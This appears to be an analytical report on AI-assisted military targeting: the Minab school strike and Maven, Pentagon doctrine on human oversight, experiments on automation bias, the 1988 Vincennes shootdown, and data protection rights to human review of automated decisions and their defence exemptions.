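In mid-March, Iranian officials gave death tolls for the school strike ranging from 168 to 180, none of which the American government had confirmed, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports lower counts made later. The Minab prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children.

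The claim that AI contributed still rests on anonymous testimony. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in them, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. These accounts could both be true, because Maven may have worked as designed while its users relied on a check it did not have. After the strike, Palantir added a check that re-examines the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

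The Pentagon has not published its own report on the strike. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to delay publication until after the elections. According to O'Connor, the report had not appeared by 26 November. No published official finding therefore shows that AI caused the strike or contributed to it.

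The most detailed public findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. That standard of proof is lower than the one a criminal court would apply. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the mission found that the United States had neither updated its targeting database nor confirmed that the building was a military objective, and that this "went beyond mere negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the report, and a White House spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

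The many reviewers in the chain could have caught the mistake only by looking beyond the label in the database. Independent evidence was easy to find, since the school operated openly and its murals were visible from space. The Pentagon had specialists in civilian harm, whose work included mapping the civilians around a target. Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90%, leaving Central Command with one person instead of ten. None of the specialists reviewed the site, and the officials could not tell whether a review would have raised questions.

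A person's file can go out of date in the same way when their phone passes to someone else. A system with 150 data feeds might track the phone precisely from street to street and still not show that it had changed hands. The extra feeds improve the estimate of the phone's location but don't make the label on the file more reliable.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, during the Minab investigation, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not release the document, but Bloomberg News read it and described it in June, in an article that NDTV republished.

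A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that humans initiate actions. It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

This would move the human from in the loop to on the loop, which matters most when the human is slow or distracted. If the officer reviewing the delivery driver's file leaves to answer the phone, a strike the software initiates may go ahead in the meantime. However, the word "actions" could also cover steps such as redirecting a drone's camera, where a missed objection would do far less harm.

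The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. An appendix says that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking", and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The document calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. It says more than earlier editions about reducing civilian harm, although by then the Pentagon had cut most of the staff who specialised in it.

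Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing present practice and the chapter is about future systems, so the two don't contradict each other. But the promise of a human in the loop covers only "critical" decisions, which might not include adding a name to a surveillance list, even if the surveillance later leads to a strike.

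### Whether speed justifies less checking

Supporters of faster targeting argue that an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. British defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are debating similar changes. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator, at which point a drone that needed permission would be useless.

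The Iran war offers some support for this view. By 10 March, Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90% and drone attacks by 83%, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that American officials value Maven's speed because it lets them disable Iranian forces before they can rebuild. Nobody has shown how much of the decline was due to the software. The benefit is clearer in defence, where a late warning can kill a crew, while a false one may make a pilot turn away unnecessarily. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time it took to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

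The same evidence gives less support to the claim that speed wins wars. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory.

Supporters also argue that getting data faster can prevent mistakes. If staff no longer spend nearly all their time collecting information, they have more time for analysis. The new doctrine says that AI can quickly corroborate data by comparing several sources. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check proposed targets against public sites such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a human. Such a check might have revealed the school at Minab.

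People under pressure also make errors that a machine would not. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes this as a case of algorithm aversion, because the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output.

This argument holds only if the army spends the time that the software saves on checking targets. It could instead use that time to attack more of them. If Maven allows ten times as many strikes, the error rate must fall by 90% to keep the number of wrong targets the same. In a hypothetical example, an older process with a 2% error rate would produce 26 wrong targets in 1,300 attacks, while a better process with a 1% error rate would produce 130 in 13,000 attacks.

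*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, which records civilian casualties, found no evidence that the early use of military AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the AI was introduced, though this does not establish that the AI caused the increase. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing military tasks. In his view, militaries don't get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

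Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) answers the argument from speed on legal grounds. The group accepts that circumstances affect which precautions are feasible, but says the standard is "not infinitely elastic". In its view, an attacker that shortens the time for verification by choosing an AI-enabled method cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. The group also calls for a moratorium on any use of AI as the basis for targeting decisions, but its argument about time pressure does not depend on that demand.

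The reply is strongest for an attack like the one that opened the Iran war. The administration chose the date and demanded an overwhelming assault, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that this order compressed the time for finalising targets. Planners hoped that striking quickly would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That was a reason for the missiles to arrive close together, but not for staff to rush the checks in the last few days before the attack. The compound in Minab was a fixed site, so an analyst could have looked at new pictures of it weeks or years earlier.

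Human Rights Watch's principle is weaker when the enemy creates the urgency. If a commander sees a missile launcher preparing to fire at a city, a long review could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The principle also doesn't specify how many minutes a review should take, so two lawyers who both accept it could still disagree about a particular strike.

Attacks on individuals often combine both kinds of pressure. A man an army has been following may be visible for only ten minutes, so officers must quickly establish where he is and who is near him. But they can find out beforehand whether he is a fighter and whether the phone they are tracking is still his. If they leave those questions until he appears on the screen, they are largely responsible for the shortage of time.

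## Experiments on whether people correct a machine's advice

More time to check a target helps only if officers use it to catch mistakes. In a real operation it is hard to know whether they do, because a wrong nomination they miss may never be discovered. Experimenters know the right answer to each question, so they can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how often people follow it.

### The West Point experiment

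In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All of these people had been to university and were 25 or younger.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds of seven or ten seconds each. In the first five real rounds, they could see enough to work out the answer from a guide, but in the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden.

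After each answer, most participants received advice and could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

The cadets changed their answers less often than the public. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 14% against 23% in their tables but 6.5% against 11.6% in their text, and they do not explain the difference. In both sets, the cadets' rate is between half and two-thirds of the public's. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to either group. But the cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public did so at almost the same rate in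 both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it could not help the cadets here because the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues counted how often people in the easier rounds with AI advice switched to a wrong answer because the AI had recommended it. They did not treat every changed answer as bias, since advice is meant to correct mistakes. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%) and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9%). Those totals include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than the public's, though with only 20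 such answers from cadets, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

Kahn and colleagues also counted how often people failed to follow correct AI advice. The shares were 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, which led them to conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. Their totals cast doubt on this conclusion because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. If 702 people each had five easier rounds, and 45% of those rounds came with AI advice, the public would have received advice about 1,580 times, close to the 1,592 rounds in the count. People who kept an answer that was already right would then appear to have rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

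### Why the result may not carry over to combat

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning that it more closely matched how much trust the adviser deserved, and suggest that military education may be the reason. The experiment shows a difference between two groups but not its cause. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with 52% for the public. Guessing would give 50%, and a person who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores, but these come from only five questions and are a crude measure of skill. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which makes it less likely that lessons about AI explain the gap. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were far more familiar.

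Even if the cadets' training did help them, they were answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course marks. The time limit put some pressure on them, but they were not tired or under fire, and no commander was pressing them for more targets. Stress can stop trained people from looking at evidence on the screen in front of them, and a survey cannot show how well the cadets would resist that effect.

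The task was also easier than reviewing a person's file. The cadets could identify the aircraft from three visible features, but the delivery driver's records contain no similar set of features that would settle whether he is a fighter. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the cadets had many errors to find, and they were free to disagree with it. An officer who approves a wrong name because orders allow 20 seconds for each may not be biased, and Kahn and colleagues note that procedures telling staff to trust a program too much would be a failure of the organisation.

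### Beginners and experts

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a public survey of about 9,000 adults. Each person received a score for their background in AI, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with some background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

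If that is right, a short introduction to AI could make officers more trusting without teaching them when the program fails. But the curve counts every change of answer, for better or worse, so a low rate among experts could mean good judgement or stubbornness. The upper end of the curve also represents few people, since only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

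### A robot that gave random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants trusted a machine far more than was warranted. The first had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 online. Participants played a drone operator and saw a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

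In each of 12 rounds, eight pictures flashed for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. After the participant answered, a robot gave its opinion. The participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random. Participants did not learn during the game whether they or the robot had been right.

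When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. They reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% and 66.7% of cases. Their initial answers were right 72.1% and 65.0% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3% after the robot disagreed. People who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer than those who did not, and those who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred more often.

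It is reasonable to follow advice when your own memory is weak. If there are two possible answers and errors are independent, a more accurate adviser is more likely to be right when you disagree. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was to assume the robot was so skilled without evidence. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the game did not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should use people with relevant experience.

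A more recent study did use military cadets, though it tested moral judgement instead of recognition. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a simulated command centre. They then had to choose between sacrificing soldiers and sacrificing civilians. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths by sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

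Several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the robot's advice changed cadets' answers about as often as the human's did. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study measures influence, not error. It also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked again. Most cadets finished with their original answer, and about a third finished with one more protective of civilians.

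### Wrong alerts, missing alerts and reliable machines

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two kinds of error. A person commits an error of commission by following wrong output, for example by approving a strike on the driver because the program flagged him. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, an analyst might fail to check the age of the driver's file because the software usually marks out-of-date files and has not marked this one.

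The West Point experiment could detect only errors of commission, because participants could revise an answer only when advice arrived. But officials described an error of omission after the strike on the school in Minab, saying that some staff had expected Maven to flag old intelligence. A reviewer who is good at rejecting dubious recommendations may still be poor at noticing what the program has left out, such as the fact that a nominated target has since left the armed group.

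Better software can make both problems worse by making people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who checks 200 recommendations and finds no errors may see little reason to keep checking. People can also lose skills they rarely use. After an Air France airliner crashed in 2009, investigators and analysts worried that autopilots had left pilots with too little practice for the rare times they had to take over.

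A more accurate program can still be safer overall, even if its reviewers become less careful. Suppose one program is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewers catch 70% of the errors, which leaves 3% of decisions wrong. A better program is wrong in 2% of cases, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20% of the errors, which leaves 1.6% wrong. The danger is that commanders will assume reviewers still catch 70% of errors and therefore send the program harder cases.

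### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. About seven minutes later the crew shot the airliner down with two missiles. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately, but the crew ignored some of the system's data.

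The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traced the first mistake to an operator who picked up a military identification signal, probably from an aircraft on the ground, attributed it to the airliner, and announced an F-14 fighter. Another crew member then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the recordings show it climbed the whole time and was at nearly 13,000 feet when the crew fired. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed these reports on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising. He later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that the data meant little to him.

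Navy medical staff suggested that the crew member had shown "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced a fighter was attacking and unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit that belief. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system alone.

Kahn and colleagues, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, both write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The official report contradicts this. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people had to do so. The crew therefore rejected correct altitude data, not a correct identification. The design of the ship's displays also contributed. The captain's large screens did not show altitude as it changed, and Crowe recommended exploring ways to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

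*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, offers another explanation for the false descent. In this account, the computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about the old number, he received correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. The 1988 investigators, however, had found no crossover of track numbers. If Cox is right, the failure was partly that one aircraft was mistaken for another, much as a surveillance file might attribute a phone's movements to someone who has given the phone away.

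How much the false altitude reports mattered is also uncertain. Crowe doubted that a correct report would have changed the outcome, because the aircraft kept approaching without answering warnings and the captain had less than five minutes to decide while fighting the boats. But the head of Central Command thought the last false report might have been pivotal.

American Patriot missile crews made the reverse mistake in Iraq in 2003, when the system misclassified friendly aircraft and three people died. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out that Patriot and Aegis worked similarly, but the Army had taught its crews to trust the automatic mode while the Navy favoured human decisions. Each approach led to a disaster, so simply telling crews to trust the machine less is not a safe answer.

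### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Deciding before seeing the advice.** Participants in all these experiments gave their own answer first, and many still followed wrong advice. Answering first is therefore not enough, though it may help. The experiments cannot show how much, because no comparison group saw the advice first. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which making people reason for themselves reduced excessive trust in AI. Ways to do this include giving people time to think before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. The study used a meal-planning task, which is very different from choosing a target.

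A first answer may also be less independent than it looks. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased program kept making its errors after the experimenters took it away. The bias also spread to ambiguous examples. An analyst who has used a scoring program for a year may have learned to judge suspects the way it scores them.

The cadets considered how thoroughly an adviser had been tested, so accurate information about testing could help them decide when to resist its advice. A general warning seems to do less. Holbrook's robot told people that it could be wrong, and most followed it anyway, although no group worked without the warning for comparison. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti, which found that designs work best when they push people to verify the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple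 or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For example, "Forty short stops in a week" is a clear and true explanation of why a program flagged the driver, but it could make an officer more confident in a wrong result.

An army could plant wrong nominations among the real ones, stop them before anyone acted on them, and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed. The finding about consistently accurate machines gives some reason to expect that this would keep people alert. The aircraft and drone experiments measured how often people missed planted errors. But participants got no feedback on their mistakes in the real rounds, so these experiments do not show whether feedback improves later performance.

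**Training.** The West Point result is encouraging, but the study did not randomly assign people to military training. The content of training probably matters as much as the amount. A critical review of Patriot training found too many rote drills and too little practice in judgement. The air-threat adviser on the *Vincennes* was fully qualified and had served aboard for five years, but he did not look at his display.

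The European Union requires two people to verify some biometric matches separately, according to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. If each reviewer follows 18% of wrong advice, both would follow it only about 3% of the time if they judge independently, but 18% of the time if the second simply trusts the first.

None of the experiments described here tested pairs of reviewers, but several people aboard the *Vincennes* could have acted as a check. Three other crew members supported the report that the airliner was descending, and Crowe noted that they might not have reached that view independently. Cox writes that the captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had watched the aircraft climb and judged it civilian. The captain kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes* crew, with their better radar, knew more.

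### How often people caught the errors

The results are easier to compare using the share of cases in which people ended up with the right answer when the advice was wrong. The experimenters do not report this directly, but it can be roughly estimated from their figures. For the aircraft test, the estimate is the share of practice answers that were right minus the share of wrong advice that people followed. For the drone test, it is the share of first answers that were right multiplied by how often people kept their answer when the robot disagreed.

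| Participants | Right on their own | Right when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets (aircraft) | 77% | 69% |
| Comparable public (aircraft) | 52% | 34% |
| University participants (drone) | 72% | 30% |
| Online participants (drone) | 65% | 21% |

The aircraft figures are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit. The drone figures are slightly too low, because people whose first answer was right were less likely to give it up. Even so, human review caught between about a fifth and two-thirds of the errors. It worked best for people who were good at the task and could see the evidence they needed, and worst for people who had to rely on a fleeting memory.

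Reviewers' unaided accuracy, shown in the middle column, also limits how many of the software's mistakes they are likely to catch. A reviewer who would misjudge the driver's file without software is unlikely to catch the software's mistake about him, however sceptical they are. An army would need to know how often analysts judge such files correctly on their own before asking whether they defer to a program.

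None of these experiments used the phone records, photographs or messages of real people, and none followed officers through a real operation. Participants also received wrong advice far more often than a working system should give it, so the results are weak evidence of whether someone would notice one bad nomination in a long shift. The officers who described Lavender gave an error rate for the program, but not for the people who reviewed its output. The number of overrides would not reveal the reviewers' error rate. If officers reject five names out of 100, they may have caught every mistake, or they may have rejected five fighters and approved ten civilians.

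To find out, a separate team would have to reinvestigate a random sample of both the approved and the rejected names, with plenty of time and without seeing the first decision. This is feasible for detainees, because investigators can question them and call their employers. It is much harder after a strike, because the person who could have explained the phone records may be dead.

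## The right to human review in data protection law, and its exemption for defence

Outside war, someone whom a machine has judged wrongly can often demand that a human review the decision. European data protection law gives people this right when, for example, software refuses them a loan or a job. If the same law covered a delivery driver flagged by a military program, he could ask why it had flagged him, explain his bread deliveries and have a human reconsider his file. Usually it doesn't cover him, because data protection laws exempt much of what armies do. But the exemptions vary a good deal, and only some armies have a duty of human review.

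### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The best-known version of the right is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require human intervention to be one of them.

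The right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could have a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal and claim that a human had decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, a Lavender score that an officer approved after 20 seconds would probably count as an automated decision, though EU law does not bind the Israeli military.

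Police forces in the EU follow a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 11, *Automated individual decision-making*, prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions. That law must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention. The rule rarely applies. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, notes in its guidance on the British equivalent, *Right not to be subject to automated decision making*, that police seldom take adverse decisions by purely automated means. When a system reports a match, an officer usually decides whether to make an arrest, and Article 11 sets no standard for how carefully that officer must check the match.

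Convention 108+ is the modernised version of the data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a 46-country body separate from the EU. Article 9 gives people the right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision unless someone takes their views into consideration. They can also ask for the reasoning behind the processing. Convention 108+ was not yet in force in November 2025, according to a post on military data in the Open Legal Blog Archive.

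A person can usually exercise these rights only after a decision. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international group of data protection authorities, adopted its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* in September 2025. The resolution distinguishes "human oversight", which happens throughout the decision-making process, from "human review", which happens afterwards and lets the affected person put their case. The authorities consider oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can get help only after they have suffered a decision's effects. For example, a right to ask for review could get the driver released from detention but could not help him after a missile strike.

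The resolution also accepts that monitoring every decision may be impractical at great scale or speed, and suggests checking samples instead. An army with thousands of nominations might favour this approach. Checking a sample would show how often the program was wrong, but would not protect anyone whose file was not checked. The resolution is not binding, and the US Federal Trade Commission abstained from adopting it.

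### A stop button and a second pair of eyes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies design their systems as well as how organisations use them. Its strictest design rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include most software for recognising people at a distance. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

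- understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities correspond closely to evaluating, overriding and halting. The rights in Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 11 of the police directive cover one person's case at a time. Other articles of both laws let a data protection authority restrict or ban the processing, which could halt a program that repeats the same mistake about everyone. That authority is an outside regulator, whereas the AI Act gives the stop button to the people overseeing the system.

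An extra rule applies to remote biometric identification, which is recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule covers a camera that identifies the driver's face in traffic, but probably not a scanner on which he places his finger, because he takes an active part. The checkpoint imagined earlier produced about 500 alerts a day. If two people each spent two minutes on every alert, the checks would take about 33 hours of work a day, or just over four staff on eight-hour shifts.

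EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are among the settings where a wrong match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, before most of these duties had taken effect. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), members voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 14 does not bind even a police force. Since February 2025, however, a related rule in the Act has barred police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone solely because live face recognition in a public place produced a match.

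The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people working with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Under Article 14, overseers of high-risk systems are still expected to understand those systems' limits, but the change removes a safeguard for everyone else. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before Parliament and the Council in spring 2026, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

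### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Article 22. The new Article 22A, *Automated processing and significant decisions*, treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in reaching it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 22A*. Profiling means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour, as SKYNET and Lavender did.

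The bank can therefore no longer avoid the rules by having a clerk who confirms everything. But the test does not specify how long the reviewer must spend or what they must see, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. An officer who had read the driver's records, could telephone the bakery and was free to clear him would probably pass, while one who had only a score and a minute for each name probably would not.

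The same reform also relaxed the law to let most organisations make significant decisions by machine alone, as long as they offer safeguards such as human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. British law therefore restricts an automated decision based on the driver's face more tightly than one based on his phone calls, although a behavioural score may be less reliable. The data protection changes are now all in force, according to the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*.

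One arrangement in the rules for British police could suit an army. A police force may withhold the usual safeguards, such as telling the person about the decision, if this is necessary to protect an investigation or national security. The force itself must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

### Where each law stops

Under Article 2, *Material scope*, the GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, to member states' activities under the common foreign and security policy, or to policing. The preamble gives national security as an example of an activity outside EU law.

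These limits depend on the activity, so an army is not exempt in everything it does. Its recruitment records, for instance, are ordinary personnel files. The Court of Justice has also read the national security limit narrowly. In 2020 it held that EU law applies when a state orders telephone companies to pass customers' data to its security agencies. If the agencies intercept calls without involving a company, national law generally applies instead. EU law could therefore protect the driver's phone records while his phone company is handing them over, but not after they reach an intelligence unit.

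The AI Act's exclusion is broader. It covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the activity, so it applies to private contractors as well as armies. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the 2026 amendments changed other parts of the same article but not this exclusion. According to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, the exclusion took shape in the final stages of the negotiations, and national security is hard to distinguish from public security. For example, soldiers guarding a railway station against terrorists could be protecting either.

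The AI Act's *Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that public international law governs military activities and is the more appropriate framework. This justification is weaker because international law lacks detailed rules on automated decisions about people.

The Act exempts only systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same face recognition system to police forces and armies, the police sales therefore oblige it to build in the means to override and stop the system. The army's copy has the same functions, but the Act does not oblige the army to let anyone use them. When an army uses a system sold only for civilian or police work for military purposes, that use is also outside the Act, according to DATUREX's *Recital 24*.

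The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes matters relating to national defence. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law.

Convention 108+, by contrast, has no blanket exemption for the military. A state can restrict the rights in Article 9 for defence or national security, but only through a law that respects the essence of those rights and only as far as is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Military processing must also remain subject to independent and effective review. An army could probably justify not telling the driver that he is on a watchlist, but it would find it harder to justify never having anyone check whether he belongs there.

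The material scope of the British GDPR includes activities that used to fall outside EU law, such as foreign and security policy. It therefore covers the Ministry of Defence in principle, even when the ministry handles data abroad. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets the ministry set aside most individual rights, including those on automated decisions, when an exemption is "required" for defence purposes or to safeguard national security. Inconvenience alone should not meet that test, but the person affected will seldom know that the ministry has applied it.

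Britain's intelligence services have separate and weaker rules. They may not take a decision that significantly affects someone entirely by automated means, unless the law requires or authorises it or another exception applies. But a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer approved 600 names in a shift without reading any of the files, the decisions would still not count as entirely automated, because the officer had an opportunity to reject each one. The services can also set the rule aside where national security requires it.

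None of these data protection and AI laws binds the armed forces of the United States or Israel, which ran most of the systems described so far.

### What remains in war

International humanitarian law may not fill the gap, because it was written before armies held databases on whole populations. *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Times of Armed Conflict* (2022) is a collection of essays edited by Russell Buchan and Asaf Lubin for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. In the foreword, Ann Väljataga, a researcher at the centre, calls humanitarian law "surprisingly silent" on privacy. She argues that the silence cannot be deliberate, because the drafters could not have foreseen what personal data would make possible. The collection therefore starts from the assumption that human rights law plays a key role in wartime, and the title of Mary Ellen O'Connell's chapter describes data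 privacy rights as the same in war and peace.

The law of occupation does offer some indirect protection, which the Open Legal Blog Archive post works through:

- Article 43 of the Hague Regulations obliges an occupier to restore and ensure public order and civil life. Surveillance that disrupts daily life more than security requires could breach it.
- Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention requires respect for civilians' persons, manners and customs, and forbids exposing them to public curiosity. Soldiers who share an identifiable photograph of a detainee with people who don't need to see it could breach this rule.
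- Article 33 forbids collective punishment, which could include using data to restrict a whole community in order to punish it.

A person relying on these rules has to show that the processing caused harm and went beyond what was necessary, whereas under the GDPR people can demand access to their data without proving harm. These rules also exclude the occupying power's own nationals.

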